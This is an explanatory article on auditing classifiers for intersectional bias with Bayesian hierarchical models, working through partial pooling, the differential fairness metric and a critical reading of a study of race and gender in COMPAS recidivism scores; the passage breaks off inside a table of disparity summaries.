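# Measuring intersectional bias in classifiers with Bayesian hierarchical models

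## Why intersecting groups are hard to audit, and what a hierarchical model does

A classifier is a computer program that puts each case into one of a few categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse, or defendants likely or unlikely to reoffend. Intersectional bias in a classifier is unequal treatment that depends on a combination of personal characteristics, such as race, gender and age. It can exist even if the classifier treats women and men alike on average, and Black and white people alike on average. Intersectional bias is hard to measure because there are many combinations and most contain few people, so the rate an analyst computes for any one of them depends heavily on chance. One way to address this is to use a Bayesian hierarchical model, which estimates the rates of all the groups together.

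### What an audit compares

Auditing a classifier means checking its decisions for unequal treatment, usually without access to its inner workings. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017), the auditor knows each person's protected attributes, the classifier's decision and the true outcome. Protected attributes are the characteristics, such as race, gender or age, by which the audit compares people. The auditor does not need the classifier's other inputs and may not know that they exist. For instance, a credit scoring company may have bought consumer data that it does not disclose.

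The auditor computes rates from these facts. The selection rate of a group is the share of its members who receive the positive decision, which can be welcome (a loan) or unwelcome (a "high risk" label). The error rate is the share for whom the decision and the true outcome disagree. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative true outcome whom the classifier labels positive. The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive true outcome whom it labels negative. Suppose 40 of 100 defendants go on to reoffend, and a classifier flags 30 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60. Its selection rate is 42 percent, its error rate 22 percent, its false positive rate 12/60 or 20 percent, and its false negative rate 10/40 or 25 percent. The false positive and false negative rates are each computed from only part of the group, which matters when the group is already small.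 All the rates except the selection rate also require true outcomes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) points out that these are often expensive to establish.

Most fairness measures are single-attribute metrics, which compare such rates across one protected attribute at a time, for example between women and men or between racial groups. An intersectional audit compares intersectional groups, which are groups of people who share the same value of every protected attribute in the audit, such as Hispanic women over 80.

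### Bias that single-attribute metrics miss

The term intersectionality comes from the legal scholar Crenshaw's (1989) critique of American discrimination law, *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*. One of her cases was DeGraffenreid v. General Motors, in which five Black women challenged a rule that the most recently hired workers be laid off first. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal opinion, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company's St. Louis plant had employed one Black woman before 1970, a janitor, and the layoffs of January 1974 included every Black woman in production there. In 1976 the district court found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women for years (white women, as Crenshaw observed), and it dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another suit. It would hear a claim about race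 or about sex, "but not a combination of both", and it worried about new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The appeals court did "not subscribe entirely" to this reasoning, though it upheld part of the judgment on other grounds. Crenshaw concluded that under such rulings the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or Black men.

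An audit can go wrong in the same way. Take four groups of equal size and a classifier with these selection rates:

| | Women | Men | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| White | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who checks one attribute at a time finds that 50 percent of women and 50 percent of men receive the positive decision, and the same rates for Black and white people. Yet Black men are four times as likely as Black women to receive it. Kearns and colleagues give an extreme example, a classifier that selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. They call this pattern fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, but the term covers accidental cases as well as deliberate ones. They also found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness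 of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts later experiments that tested several common bias-reduction techniques for the same problem. The resulting classifiers often passed on each attribute separately but failed for intersectional groups.

The additive prediction for a group is the rate one would expect if each attribute had its own separate effect and the effects simply added up. In the same table, the overall rate is 50 percent, and being Black and being a woman each shift it by 0 points, so the additive prediction for Black women is 50 percent. The interaction is a group's rate minus its additive prediction. All the bias in this table is interaction, which is −30 points for Black women and white men and +30 points for the other two groups.

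A classifier can also be biased without any interaction between race and gender. Suppose it selects 80 percent of white men, 60 percent of white women, 40 percent of Black men and 20 percent of Black women. The overall rate is again 50 percent, but race now shifts it by 20 points either way and gender by 10. The additive prediction for Black women is 50 − 20 − 10 = 20 percent, which is their actual rate, and the predictions for the other three groups are also correct. Single-attribute metrics would detect this bias but understate it. They would show a race gap of 40 points and a gender gap of 20, but the widest gap between two groups is 60.

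The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to add the effects. Many statistical models use log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because log odds can take any value, while a percentage must stay between 0 and 100. Suppose one group has a rate of 10 percent, and two other groups, which each differ from it on a different attribute, have rates of 20 percent. For the group that differs on both attributes, adding percentage points predicts a rate of 30 percent, and adding log odds predicts 36 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent, there is no interaction in percentage points but a negative interaction in log odds.

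Crenshaw wrote that the intersectional experience "is greater than the sum of racism and sexism". Researchers who measure intersectional effects mostly don't read this as a claim about statistical interactions, although it can sound like one. In *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024) argue that intersectionality is a framework for thinking about how systems of oppression shape people's experience, whereas an interaction in a regression describes how those experiences affect one particular outcome. Failing to find an interaction therefore neither proves nor disproves that the experiences exist. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), an audit of language models, counts a group as intersectional only when its interaction is not zero, but calls this "a working definition rather than the theory's own".

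### Many groups, few people

The obvious remedy for gerrymandering is to compute the rate for every intersectional group, but the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. With n attributes of two values each, there are 2ⁿ groups, so two attributes give 4 groups, five give 32 and ten give 1,024. Most real attributes have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues considered a plausible list for Europe with three yes-or-no attributes, a gender attribute with three values, 9 ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities. That list gives 2,592 groups, even without age.

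Dividing the same people into more groups leaves fewer in each. Evans and colleagues built a practice dataset to resemble an American health survey, with 33,000 simulated people in 384 groups by sex, race, education, income and age. The groups average 86 members, but some have fewer than 10. With the European list, the same 33,000 people would average about 13 to a group. Real data can be just as sparse. In *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) counted only 5 people in the smallest combination of gender, nationality and race in a well-known US census dataset.

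Crenshaw had already found this problem in the courts. In Moore v. Hughes Helicopters, the plaintiff had to rely on statistics about Black women alone. The court reasoned that promoting just two Black women to supervisor would have brought their number up to the expected level, and it declined to find discriminatory impact in so small a shortfall. Crenshaw noted that a workforce may not contain enough Black women for a statistically significant sample.

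The error rate measured in a small group can differ widely from the true rate by chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference, and for a true rate p and a group of n people it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If a classifier's true error rate is 10 percent, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points in a group of 10 people and just under 1 point in a group of 1,000. A group of 10 has about a 7 percent chance of containing three or more errors, which would give it an error rate of 30 percent or higher. Across 384 such groups, an auditor should expect about 27 to show rates that high, even if the classifier has the same true error rate in every group.

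*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how auditing becomes hopeless as groups are divided more finely, because the uncertainty about each disparity eventually exceeds the disparity itself. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists two kinds of mistake that auditors make when they ignore this uncertainty. They raise false alarms when they mistake random fluctuation for bias, and they miss harms when they overlook a small but well-established disparity in a large group.

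Auditors can work around the problem in several ways without a hierarchical model, but each has a drawback. Leaving out small groups excludes some of the people an intersectional audit is meant to help. Kearns and colleagues keep every group but multiply its disparity by its share of the population, so that unreliable figures from tiny groups have little effect on the result. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard of fairness for minorities. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 percent of the population can never fail the test, even if the classifier is wrong about all its members and right about everybody else.

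Another option is to test each group for statistical significance and correct for the number of tests. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) calculates that eight independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have a 34 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. In the paper's example, a programme for premature infants at eight sites, the correction cut the number of sites with a significant effect from seven to five. With hundreds of groups, the threshold becomes so strict that only a very large disparity, or one in a large group, can pass it.

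### Building the simplest hierarchical model

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel model, assumes that the groups have something in common. The same classifier made all the decisions, so its record on women and on Black people in general is some guide to its record on Black women. The model's lower level describes the data within each group, and its upper level describes how the groups' true rates are distributed.

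At the lower level, let group j contain nⱼ people, of whom the classifier gets yⱼ wrong, and let θⱼ be the group's true error rate. If each person is an independent trial with that chance of error, the count follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

yⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, θⱼ)

At the upper level, the true rates are themselves draws from a shared normal distribution, the bell curve:

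θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here μ is the centre of the distribution, the typical error rate, and τ² is the between-group variance: how much the true rates differ across groups once sampling noise is out of the way. Its square root τ is easier to read, because it is in percentage points. (Working models usually place the bell curve on the log odds, so that no rate can fall below zero. Percentages make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

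The analyst does not know μ or τ either, so gives each a prior, a set of probabilities for its possible values before seeing the data. For a model this simple, Gelman and colleagues consider it easy to find priors that are only weakly informative, ruling out absurd values and leaving the rest to the data. To apply Bayes' rule, one multiplies three probabilities for each candidate set of values for μ, τ and all the θⱼ: the prior probability of μ and τ, the probability of those group rates given μ and τ, and the probability of the observed errors given those group rates. Rescaling the products so that they total 1 gives the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the possible values after seeing the data.

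A computer approximates the posterior by drawing thousands of sets of values from it. The average of the draws for a group is that group's estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. To estimate the probability that the classifier makes more errors on one group than on another, an auditor calculates the share of draws in which it does.

The size of τ determines how much the groups' estimates influence one another. If τ is zero, every group has the same true rate, and the best estimate for all of them is the overall rate, which statisticians call complete pooling. If τ is infinite, data from one group don't inform the estimate for another, and each group's estimate is its raw rate. For values in between, each estimate moves from the group's raw rate toward the overall rate, and it moves further when the group is small. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. The model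 estimates τ from the data along with its other parameters, so the analyst does not have to choose the amount of pooling in advance.

Baseball records give some evidence that the adjustment goes in the right direction. A tutorial from Stan, a software package for fitting Bayesian models, uses the records of 18 players in the 1970 season, split into their first 45 times at bat and the rest of the year. The six players with the best early records all did worse afterwards, and the three with the worst early records all did better. Roberto Clemente's batting average fell from 40 percent to 35, and Thurman Munson's rose from 18 percent to 32. The early records were extreme partly because of luck, which did not carry over to the rest of the season.

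### A worked example

For a group's rate, partial pooling amounts to a weighted average. The group's own raw rate receives the weight

τ² / (τ² + sampling variance)

and the overall rate receives the remainder. The sampling variance is the square of the standard error, p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose a classifier's overall error rate is 10 percent and τ is 3 percentage points. Two groups each have an observed error rate of 30 percent, one with 10 people (3 errors) and the other with 1,000 (300 errors). If we use the overall rate for p, the sampling variance is 0.09/10 = 0.009 for the small group and 0.09/1,000 = 0.00009 for the large one, while τ² is 0.03² = 0.0009.

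The small group's own rate gets a weight of 0.0009/0.0099, or about 9 percent, so its estimate is 10 + 0.09 × 20, or about 12 percent. The large group's rate gets a weight of 0.0009/0.00099, or about 91 percent, so its estimate is about 28 percent. Although the two groups have the same raw rate, the small group's estimated error rate is close to the usual 10 percent, while the large group's is nearly three times that.

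The two variances are equal at n = 100, so in this example all the other groups together provide about as much information about a group as 100 of its own members would. The textbook chapter *Multilevel linear models* makes the same comparison for radon in Minnesota homes, where the shared distribution provides about as much information as 5 measurements from a county. Lac Qui Parle, which had the highest average of the 85 counties, had only 2 measurements.

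These figures are approximate. Using each group's own 30 percent for p would have given estimates of about 11 and 26 percent; a full Bayesian fit uses the binomial counts directly and does not require choosing p. The value of τ matters more. With τ at 10 points instead of 3, the same three errors among ten people would give an estimate of about 20 percent. A real audit that included the large group would also be unlikely to produce a τ of 3 points, since a true rate of 28 percent would be six τs above the centre. Fitting the model to such data would raise τ and weaken the pooling for every group, including the small one.

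Pooling also affects comparisons among many groups. A Bonferroni correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens the intervals around them. A hierarchical model moves the estimates toward each other, so fewer of the gaps between them look large. Gelman and colleagues argue that the multiple comparisons problem can disappear once the analyst models the groups together, though they concede that this approach depends more on the model. That dependence matters in an audit because the estimate for a small group that the classifier does treat badly will also move toward the average.

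Pooling toward a better target eases this somewhat. Foulds and colleagues replace the single centre μ with an additive prediction for each group, which sums the separate effects of its race, gender and other attributes on the log-odds scale. A small group's estimate then moves toward that prediction. If the additive prediction for the group of 10 were 16 percent, its estimate would be about 17 percent instead of 12. In this version of the model, τ² is the variance of the interactions, which measures how far the true rates scatter around their additive predictions.

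### Two meanings of "variance of bias"

"The Variance of Bias", the subtitle of Foulds and colleagues' paper, refers to uncertainty about a measured bias. An auditor estimates a measure of unfairness, and its posterior distribution shows how far off the estimate might be. This distribution narrows as the auditor collects more data.

The phrase can also refer to the spread of bias across groups, meaning how much the classifier's true performance varies from one group to the next. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) set out to estimate this spread in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, and they keep it strictly separate from the sampling variance of each group's measured performance. Because the spread is a property of the classifier and the population, collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the spread itself.

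In the worked example, the spread, τ, is 3 points throughout. The uncertainty, measured by the posterior standard deviation, is 2.9 points for the group of 10 and 0.9 points for the group of 1,000. The small group's uncertainty is almost as large as the spread because data from ten people add little to what we can already infer from the other groups.

Raw rates mix real differences between groups with sampling noise. If every group had 10 members and the true error rates had a standard deviation of 3 points, the observed rates would have a standard deviation of about 10 points. An auditor who took that figure at face value would overestimate the variation between groups by a factor of about three. A hierarchical model estimates the real differences and the noise together. It also gives a posterior distribution for τ, the spread between groups, which shows how uncertain that spread is. With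 only four groups, as in the race-by-gender table, the uncertainty can be very large.

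## Race and gender in the COMPAS recidivism scores

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Several US states, including Florida and New York, have used it, and judges can consider its scores when deciding bail and sentences. As *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) explains, the scores run from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

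In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. Foulds and colleagues quote its main figures. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, it labelled 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as lower risk. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, disputed the findings.

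These figures compare defendants by race alone, but Foulds and colleagues used the same data to examine race and gender together. They describe their study as the first to consider intersectionality, fairness metrics for several attributes and the uncertainty of small samples all together, though earlier work had studied each. Their 2018 preprint and the revised version published in 2020 differ in their race categories and in some of their results.

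### Differential fairness

The study's main metric comes from a companion paper. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, define differential fairness by a number ε, the smallest value for which

e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | group i) / P(y | group j) ≤ e^ε

holds for every outcome y and every pair of intersectional groups i and j. To calculate it, one takes the highest and lowest group probabilities of each outcome and subtracts their logarithms. The largest of these differences is ε:

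ε = max over y of [log maxⱼ P(y | j) − log minⱼ P(y | j)]

If all groups have the same probabilities, ε is zero. An ε of log 3, or about 1.1, means one group is three times as likely as another to receive some outcome.

The paper illustrates the calculation with invented university admissions, using numbers borrowed from a medical study of kidney stones:

| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
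|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

The university's admission rates range from 68.8 percent in the least successful group to 93.1 percent in the most successful, a log ratio of 0.30. The refusal rates for the same groups are 31.3 percent and 6.9 percent, a log ratio of 1.511. The value of ε is the larger log ratio, 1.511. It is 0.867 for race alone and 0.233 for gender alone.

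The intersectional ε cannot be lower than the ε for a single attribute. The admission rate for gender A is a weighted average of its rates in the two races, and an average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged. The gap between two such averages therefore cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest intersectional rates. This holds even in the admissions table, where gender A has a higher admission rate within each race but a lower rate overall because most of its applicants belong to the race with the lower admission rate.

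A low ε for race and for gender separately does not guarantee a low ε for the intersectional groups. In the fairness gerrymandering example, where a classifier selects 20 percent of Black women and of white men and 80 percent of the other two groups, ε is zero for race and zero for gender, but log 4, or 1.39, for the intersectional groups. ε also does not distinguish interactions from additive effects. The purely additive example, with selection rates of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, has the same ε of 1.39.

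With five attributes of two values each, an auditor who bounds ε for the 32 intersectional groups has also bounded it for every broader group, such as women or Black women of any age. With a metric that lacks this property, the auditor would have to check all 242 groups defined by one or more of these attributes separately.

It does not extend to variables other than protected attributes, although the paper includes a theorem that if ε is small within every university department, it is equally small for the whole university. As a counterexample, suppose one department admits 80 percent of both male and female applicants, and another admits 20 percent of each. If 90 percent of men but only 10 percent of women apply to the first department, and the rest apply to the second, ε is zero within each department. But the university as a whole admits 74 percent of men and 26 percent of women, so its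 ε is 1.05.

### The 80 percent rule

The 1978 American guidelines on employee selection provide a benchmark for ε. They count a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of −log 0.8, or 0.2231.

The legal 80 percent rule applies only to the favourable outcome, while ε covers every outcome. In the admissions table, the ratio of admission rates is 0.94 for gender and 0.82 for race, so both attributes pass the rule, but the intersectional groups fail it with a ratio of 0.74. Although gender passes the rule, its ε of 0.233 is above the benchmark of 0.2231, because refusals differ by a larger ratio than admissions do. An ε above the benchmark therefore does not prove a breach of the rule, even in employment, the field for which the guidelines were written.

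### Subgroup fairness and bias amplification

The study also estimates the metric of Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's disparity by the group's share of the population:

γ = max over groups g of |P(positive) − P(positive | g)| × P(g)

Suppose a classifier gives the positive decision to 10 percent of one group and 80 percent of everyone else. If the group makes up half the population, γ is 0.175. If it makes up 1 percent, γ is 0.007, although the classifier treats its members just as badly. In both cases ε is log 8, or 2.08.

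Kearns and colleagues' statistical reason for the weighting was that it makes the accuracy of γ depend on the size of the whole sample. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Differential Fairness* that estimating ε requires a reasonable amount of data in every intersectional group, which they call "the price of removing the minority-biasing term". Most of the Bayesian study is an attempt to reduce the amount of data needed in each group.

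Its third metric, bias amplification, compares a classifier with the world it describes. If ε₁ is the differential fairness of the true outcomes, such as who actually reoffended, and ε₂ is that of the classifier's labels, then

bias amplification = ε₂ − ε₁

An amplification of 0.5 means that the largest ratio between groups is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as large in the labels as in the outcomes. Foulds and colleagues describe ε as a relatively progressive measure and amplification as a more conservative one, since it includes only the inequality that the classifier adds. Positive amplification means that the gap between at least one pair of groups has widened, while negative amplification means that the widest gap has narrowed, though others may have grown.

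### Why raw counts fail

The simplest estimate of a group's probability is the raw rate N_y / N, the number of members with outcome y divided by the size of the group. In the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, Foulds and colleagues show how quickly the groups shrink:

| Attributes | Median group | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14,719 | 9,216 |
| Gender, nationality | 5,195 | 963 |
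| Gender, nationality, race | 172 | 5 |

If a classifier selects none of the five people in the smallest group, their estimated selection probability is zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so ε becomes infinite regardless of the data on everybody else. When the true selection rate is 20 percent, there is about a one in three chance that the classifier selects nobody in a group of five.

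One repair, which the companion paper had already proposed, is to give the probabilities a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution for a set of probabilities that add up to 1. In effect, this adds α imaginary people with each outcome to every group. With two outcomes the estimate becomes

(N_y + α) / (N + 2α)

which is never zero. But the result can depend heavily on α. Compare the group of five with a group of 1,000 people, 200 of whom the classifier selects. With α = 1, the estimated rates are 14.3 and 20.1 percent, and ε is 0.34. With α = 0.1, they are 1.9 and 20.0 percent, and ε is 2.34. Smoothing of this kind also moves every small group toward 50 percent, even if the classifier selects about 20 percent of every other group.

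### The hierarchical logistic regression

The hierarchical model of Foulds and colleagues instead moves small groups toward their additive predictions. It has four lines:

τ ~ Exponential(λ)

c, βᵢ ~ Normal(m, v²)

ηⱼ ~ Normal(c + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⱼ, τ²)

pⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηⱼ))

The first line gives the prior for τ (σ₂ in the paper), the typical size of the interactions. An exponential distribution is highest at zero and declines steadily, so large interactions are unlikely under this prior. The analyst sets λ, and a larger λ makes them less likely.

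The second line gives priors to the intercept c, which sets the general level, and to the coefficients βᵢ. Each attribute value, such as "woman" or "Black", has its own coefficient. The analyst chooses the centre m and spread v of these priors.

The third line combines the attributes. The indicator xᵢⱼ is 1 if members of group j have attribute value i and 0 otherwise, so the sum c + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⱼ is the group's additive prediction in log odds. The groups' actual log odds, ηⱼ, vary around these predictions with standard deviation τ. The fourth line converts log odds into a probability, and the counts are binomial, as in the simplest hierarchical model.

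For example, suppose c is −1, the coefficient for men is 0.3 and the coefficient for Black defendants is 0.8. The additive prediction for Black men is 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of 52 percent. If τ is 0.2, their true probability under the model is probably between about 43 and 62 percent.

If τ is zero, the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression with no interaction terms. The full model has nearly the same structure as MAIHDA, a method that social epidemiologists developed independently.

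### From group probabilities to ε

The study's procedure, which it calls Algorithm 1, measures the classifier and the underlying data in parallel:

1. Run the classifier on a dataset and record the label it gives each person.
2. Fit the model to the true outcomes, using only the protected attributes as inputs.
3. Fit a second copy of the model to the classifier's labels.
4. Average each group's probability over the posterior draws, and compute one ε for the outcomes and one for the labels.
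5. Compute both values of ε, and their difference, separately for every posterior draw, and plot the results to show the uncertainty.

The averaged probabilities in step 4 are called the posterior predictive distribution.

The hierarchical model is not the only one that fits into steps 2 and 3, and different models can give different values of ε. Foulds and colleagues therefore also tried Bayesian model averaging, which combines the posterior distributions from K models:

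P(ε | data) = Σₖ P(ε | model k, data) × P(model k | data)

If all models are equally plausible at the start, each one's weight is proportional to the probability it gave to the observed data. That probability is a product over everyone in the dataset, so small differences add up. If one model's log probability is higher by 0.005 per person, then over 5,000 people its weight is e^25, or about 70 billion, times as large. With plenty of data, averaging can therefore give nearly all the weight to a single model.

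### The tests

Foulds and colleagues compared the hierarchical model with raw counts, smoothed counts, logistic regression, a small neural network and naive Bayes, which treats the attributes as independent of one another within each outcome. They fitted most of these twice, once with a single best set of parameters and once with the full posterior distribution.

The COMPAS dataset covers 7,214 people, with race and gender as protected attributes. The true outcome was whether a person reoffended within two years, and the classifier's label was the COMPAS score, with medium and high risk merged into one category. The Adult dataset records whether 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Its protected attributes were race, gender and nationality (American or not), and the researchers audited a logistic regression they had trained themselves.

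For the 2018 preprint, the researchers also merged the rarest races into "other", which left 16 groups in Adult and 8 in COMPAS. They noted that this probably made their methods look less useful, since pooling helps small groups most. The published version kept the original categories, which gave 20 groups in Adult and 12 in COMPAS.

The first test was to predict outcome rates in unseen data. In the preprint, the hierarchical model was not the best on any dataset, but it was the only one to beat both raw and smoothed counts every time. In the published version, it came first in about 80 percent of comparisons, sometimes by narrow margins. When the researchers used all the nationalities in Adult, which produced 157 groups, the average distance between predicted and observed income rates was 0.236 for raw counts, 0.122 for smoothed counts and 0.119 for the hierarchical model. Nearly all of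 the improvement over raw counts therefore came from having a prior rather than from the hierarchy.

A second test compared estimates of the fairness metrics with known true values. The researchers kept the real group sizes but gave each person an artificial risk score, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean depended on the group, and labelled everyone above a threshold as high risk. The true ε and γ can then be calculated from the distributions. Estimates from raw counts were close to the true values in some cases and far from them in others. The posterior predictive estimates from the hierarchical model were the closest overall. This is the study's most direct evidence that the method works, although it comes from only two artificial datasets.

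For the third test, the researchers drew random samples from the real data and watched how the estimates of ε for the classifiers changed with sample size. The smallest samples contained 1 percent of the data, which for COMPAS is about 70 people at most. The table gives the average error in ε at that size, for the preprint and the published version:

| | Adult, 2018 | Adult, 2020 | COMPAS, 2018 | COMPAS, 2020 |
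|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 2.105 | 2.295 | 0.541 | 1.524 |
| Smoothed counts | 0.740 | 0.0934 | 0.485 | 0.923 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.572 | 0.844 | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.341 | 0.089 | 0.393 | 0.153 |
| Model averaging | 1.489 | 0.5488 | 0.835 | 1.013 |

An error of 2.105 means that the estimated ratio between the most extreme groups is off by a factor of about eight. With the hierarchical model's error of 0.341, it is off by a factor of 1.4.

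The hierarchical model's advantage is less clear on COMPAS. In the preprint, its error was 0.393, about twice the 0.208 of plain Bayesian logistic regression, probably because eight groups contain little information about τ. If the interactions are small, a model that assumes they are zero loses little accuracy and avoids the noise of estimating them. In the published version, which used twelve groups, the hierarchical model had slightly lower error, 0.153 against 0.171. That difference may be due to chance, since the figures are averages over only ten random samples and are reported without standard errors.

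The smoothed counts for Adult are also puzzling. Their error fell from 0.740 to 0.0934 between the two versions, while the error of the raw counts rose. If 0.0934 is correct, simple smoothing did almost as well as the hierarchical model on Adult too.

In this third test, the researchers measured each error against the median estimate of all the models on samples as large as the full dataset, rather than against a known true value. A model that makes the same mistake as the others at that size would therefore score well.

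Bias amplification was harder to estimate than ε because it is the difference between two noisy numbers. In small samples, the models' estimates differed in whether it was positive or negative. With the full data, all the models indicated that both classifiers amplified bias as measured by ε. In the supplement, however, Foulds and colleagues report that amplification measured by γ was almost certainly positive for COMPAS but about as likely to be negative as positive for the Adult classifier.

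### The result for COMPAS

On the full COMPAS data, the hierarchical model estimated bias amplification at about 0.5, with posterior quartiles of about 0.35 and 0.65. The largest ratio between two groups was about 1.65 times as large in the COMPAS labels as in the records of reoffending. In all the models, most of the posterior probability for the labels, reoffending and the amplification lay above 0.2231, the value that matches the 80 percent rule. Foulds and colleagues called this strong evidence that COMPAS increases bias beyond the inequities in the data.

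The quartiles enclose only half of the posterior probability. If the distribution is roughly normal, there is about a 1 percent chance that the amplification is below zero and a 10 percent chance that it is below the benchmark of 0.2231. The evidence that COMPAS amplified the disparity at all is therefore stronger than the evidence that the amplification exceeded the benchmark. The benchmark is also only loosely applicable here, because the legal rule compares selection rates with each other, whereas amplification compares a classifier with the outcomes it predicts.

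The result does show that the "medium or high" label was distributed more unequally across groups of race and gender than recorded reoffending was. That can happen even if every risk estimate is correct. Suppose each member of one group has a 60 percent chance of reoffending, each member of another has a 40 percent chance, and a program estimates these chances correctly and labels everyone above 50 percent as high risk. The ε of the outcomes is log 1.5, or 0.41, but the ε of the labels is infinite because the program labels everyone in the first group and nobody in the second as high risk. Some of the amplification in COMPAS may have the same cause, and a cut-off between medium and high risk, instead of between low and medium, could have produced a different figure.

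The metric also does not measure whether people received the correct labels, which was the subject of ProPublica's complaint. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes a later extension of differential fairness to false positive rates and similar measures, but the COMPAS study did not use it. The study did not report which groups had the highest and lowest rates, or how large τ was. Its result could therefore reflect separate effects of race and gender that add together.

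Islam and colleagues point out that the recidivism label records new arrests, so it includes any bias in policing. If the police are more likely to arrest members of some groups for the same behaviour, ε₁ may be too high and the amplification too low. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that, in the two-year dataset, ProPublica had mistakenly applied a cut-off date to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. Correcting this error lowers the recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. The error has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, but ε depends on the share of people with each outcome. Removing the extra cases would change both ε₁ and ε₂, so the effect on their difference is hard to predict.

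Some researchers object to using the dataset at all. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports advice against demonstrating new fairness methods on COMPAS, because results taken out of context can mislead the wider debate on criminal justice. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) summarises the critics' complaints, which include unreliable measurement of the outcome and the protected attributes. By 2023 Islam and colleagues described their own COMPAS results as an illustration of the metric, not an endorsement of such tools. They also stressed that ε describes the program's output, and that a judge who knows more about the case may depart from that output in either direction.

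### Two technical weaknesses

Because ε depends only on the highest and lowest group probabilities, it is sensitive to noise. Suppose a classifier selects 16 groups at exactly the same rate, so that the true ε is zero, and the posterior for each group's log probability has a standard deviation of 0.2. In any one draw, some groups' probabilities will be too high by chance and others too low. The gap between the highest and lowest of 16 such log probabilities averages about 3.5 standard deviations, so the typical draw has an ε of about 0.7. Averaging each group's probability over all the draws before computing ε removes most of this noise and gives a value close to zero.

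Foulds and colleagues found this upward bias in their artificial data. The posterior median of ε was sometimes far from the true value even when the posterior predictive estimate was close to it. They recommended the posterior predictive estimate, but its uncertainty still has to be calculated from the individual draws. The same bias affects other measures of the spread between groups. In the COMPAS result it inflates both ε₂ and ε₁, so subtracting one from the other cancels some of it. How much remains depends on whether the model's estimates were equally uncertain for the labels and the outcomes.

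The other weakness is how the researchers computed the posterior. The most reliable general approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior itself and becomes more accurate the longer it runs. The study instead used automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), which picks a simple family of distributions, often independent normal curves, and finds the member that best matches the posterior. This is faster, but the match can be poor, and the usual criterion for choosing it favours approximations that are too narrow over ones that are too wide.

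Correlated parameters make the problem worse. If two parameters have a normal posterior with a correlation of 0.9, the best approximation with independent distributions gives each only 44 percent of its true standard deviation. The hierarchical model is likely to have such correlations, because raising the intercept c and lowering all the gender coefficients by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The published quartiles of 0.35 and 0.65 may therefore be too close together. Refitting the model with Markov chain Monte Carlo would be a feasible check, because the model has only about 20 parameters for the 12 groups.

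## How much a classifier's accuracy really varies across groups in census data

Noise inflates other measures of disparity besides differential fairness (ε). Lum and colleagues found an upward bias in every summary of disparity they examined, including some built into auditing software. They derived a correction for one of them, the variance across groups, and tried it on a classifier that predicts incomes in the Adult census data. The between-group variance τ² in a hierarchical model measures the same quantity, so their method shows how well an auditor can estimate it without such a model.

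### Six ways to summarise many groups

A developer may have hundreds of candidate classifiers, too many to compare group by group, so auditors reduce each classifier's group accuracies to a single number. Lum and colleagues list six ways to do this. The last column of the table gives the result of each for three groups with accuracies of 70, 80 and 90 percent.

| Summary | Calculation | Example |
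|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | Highest rate minus lowest | 20 points |
| Largest ratio | Highest rate divided by lowest | 1.29 |
| Largest deviation | Greatest distance from the average | 10 points |
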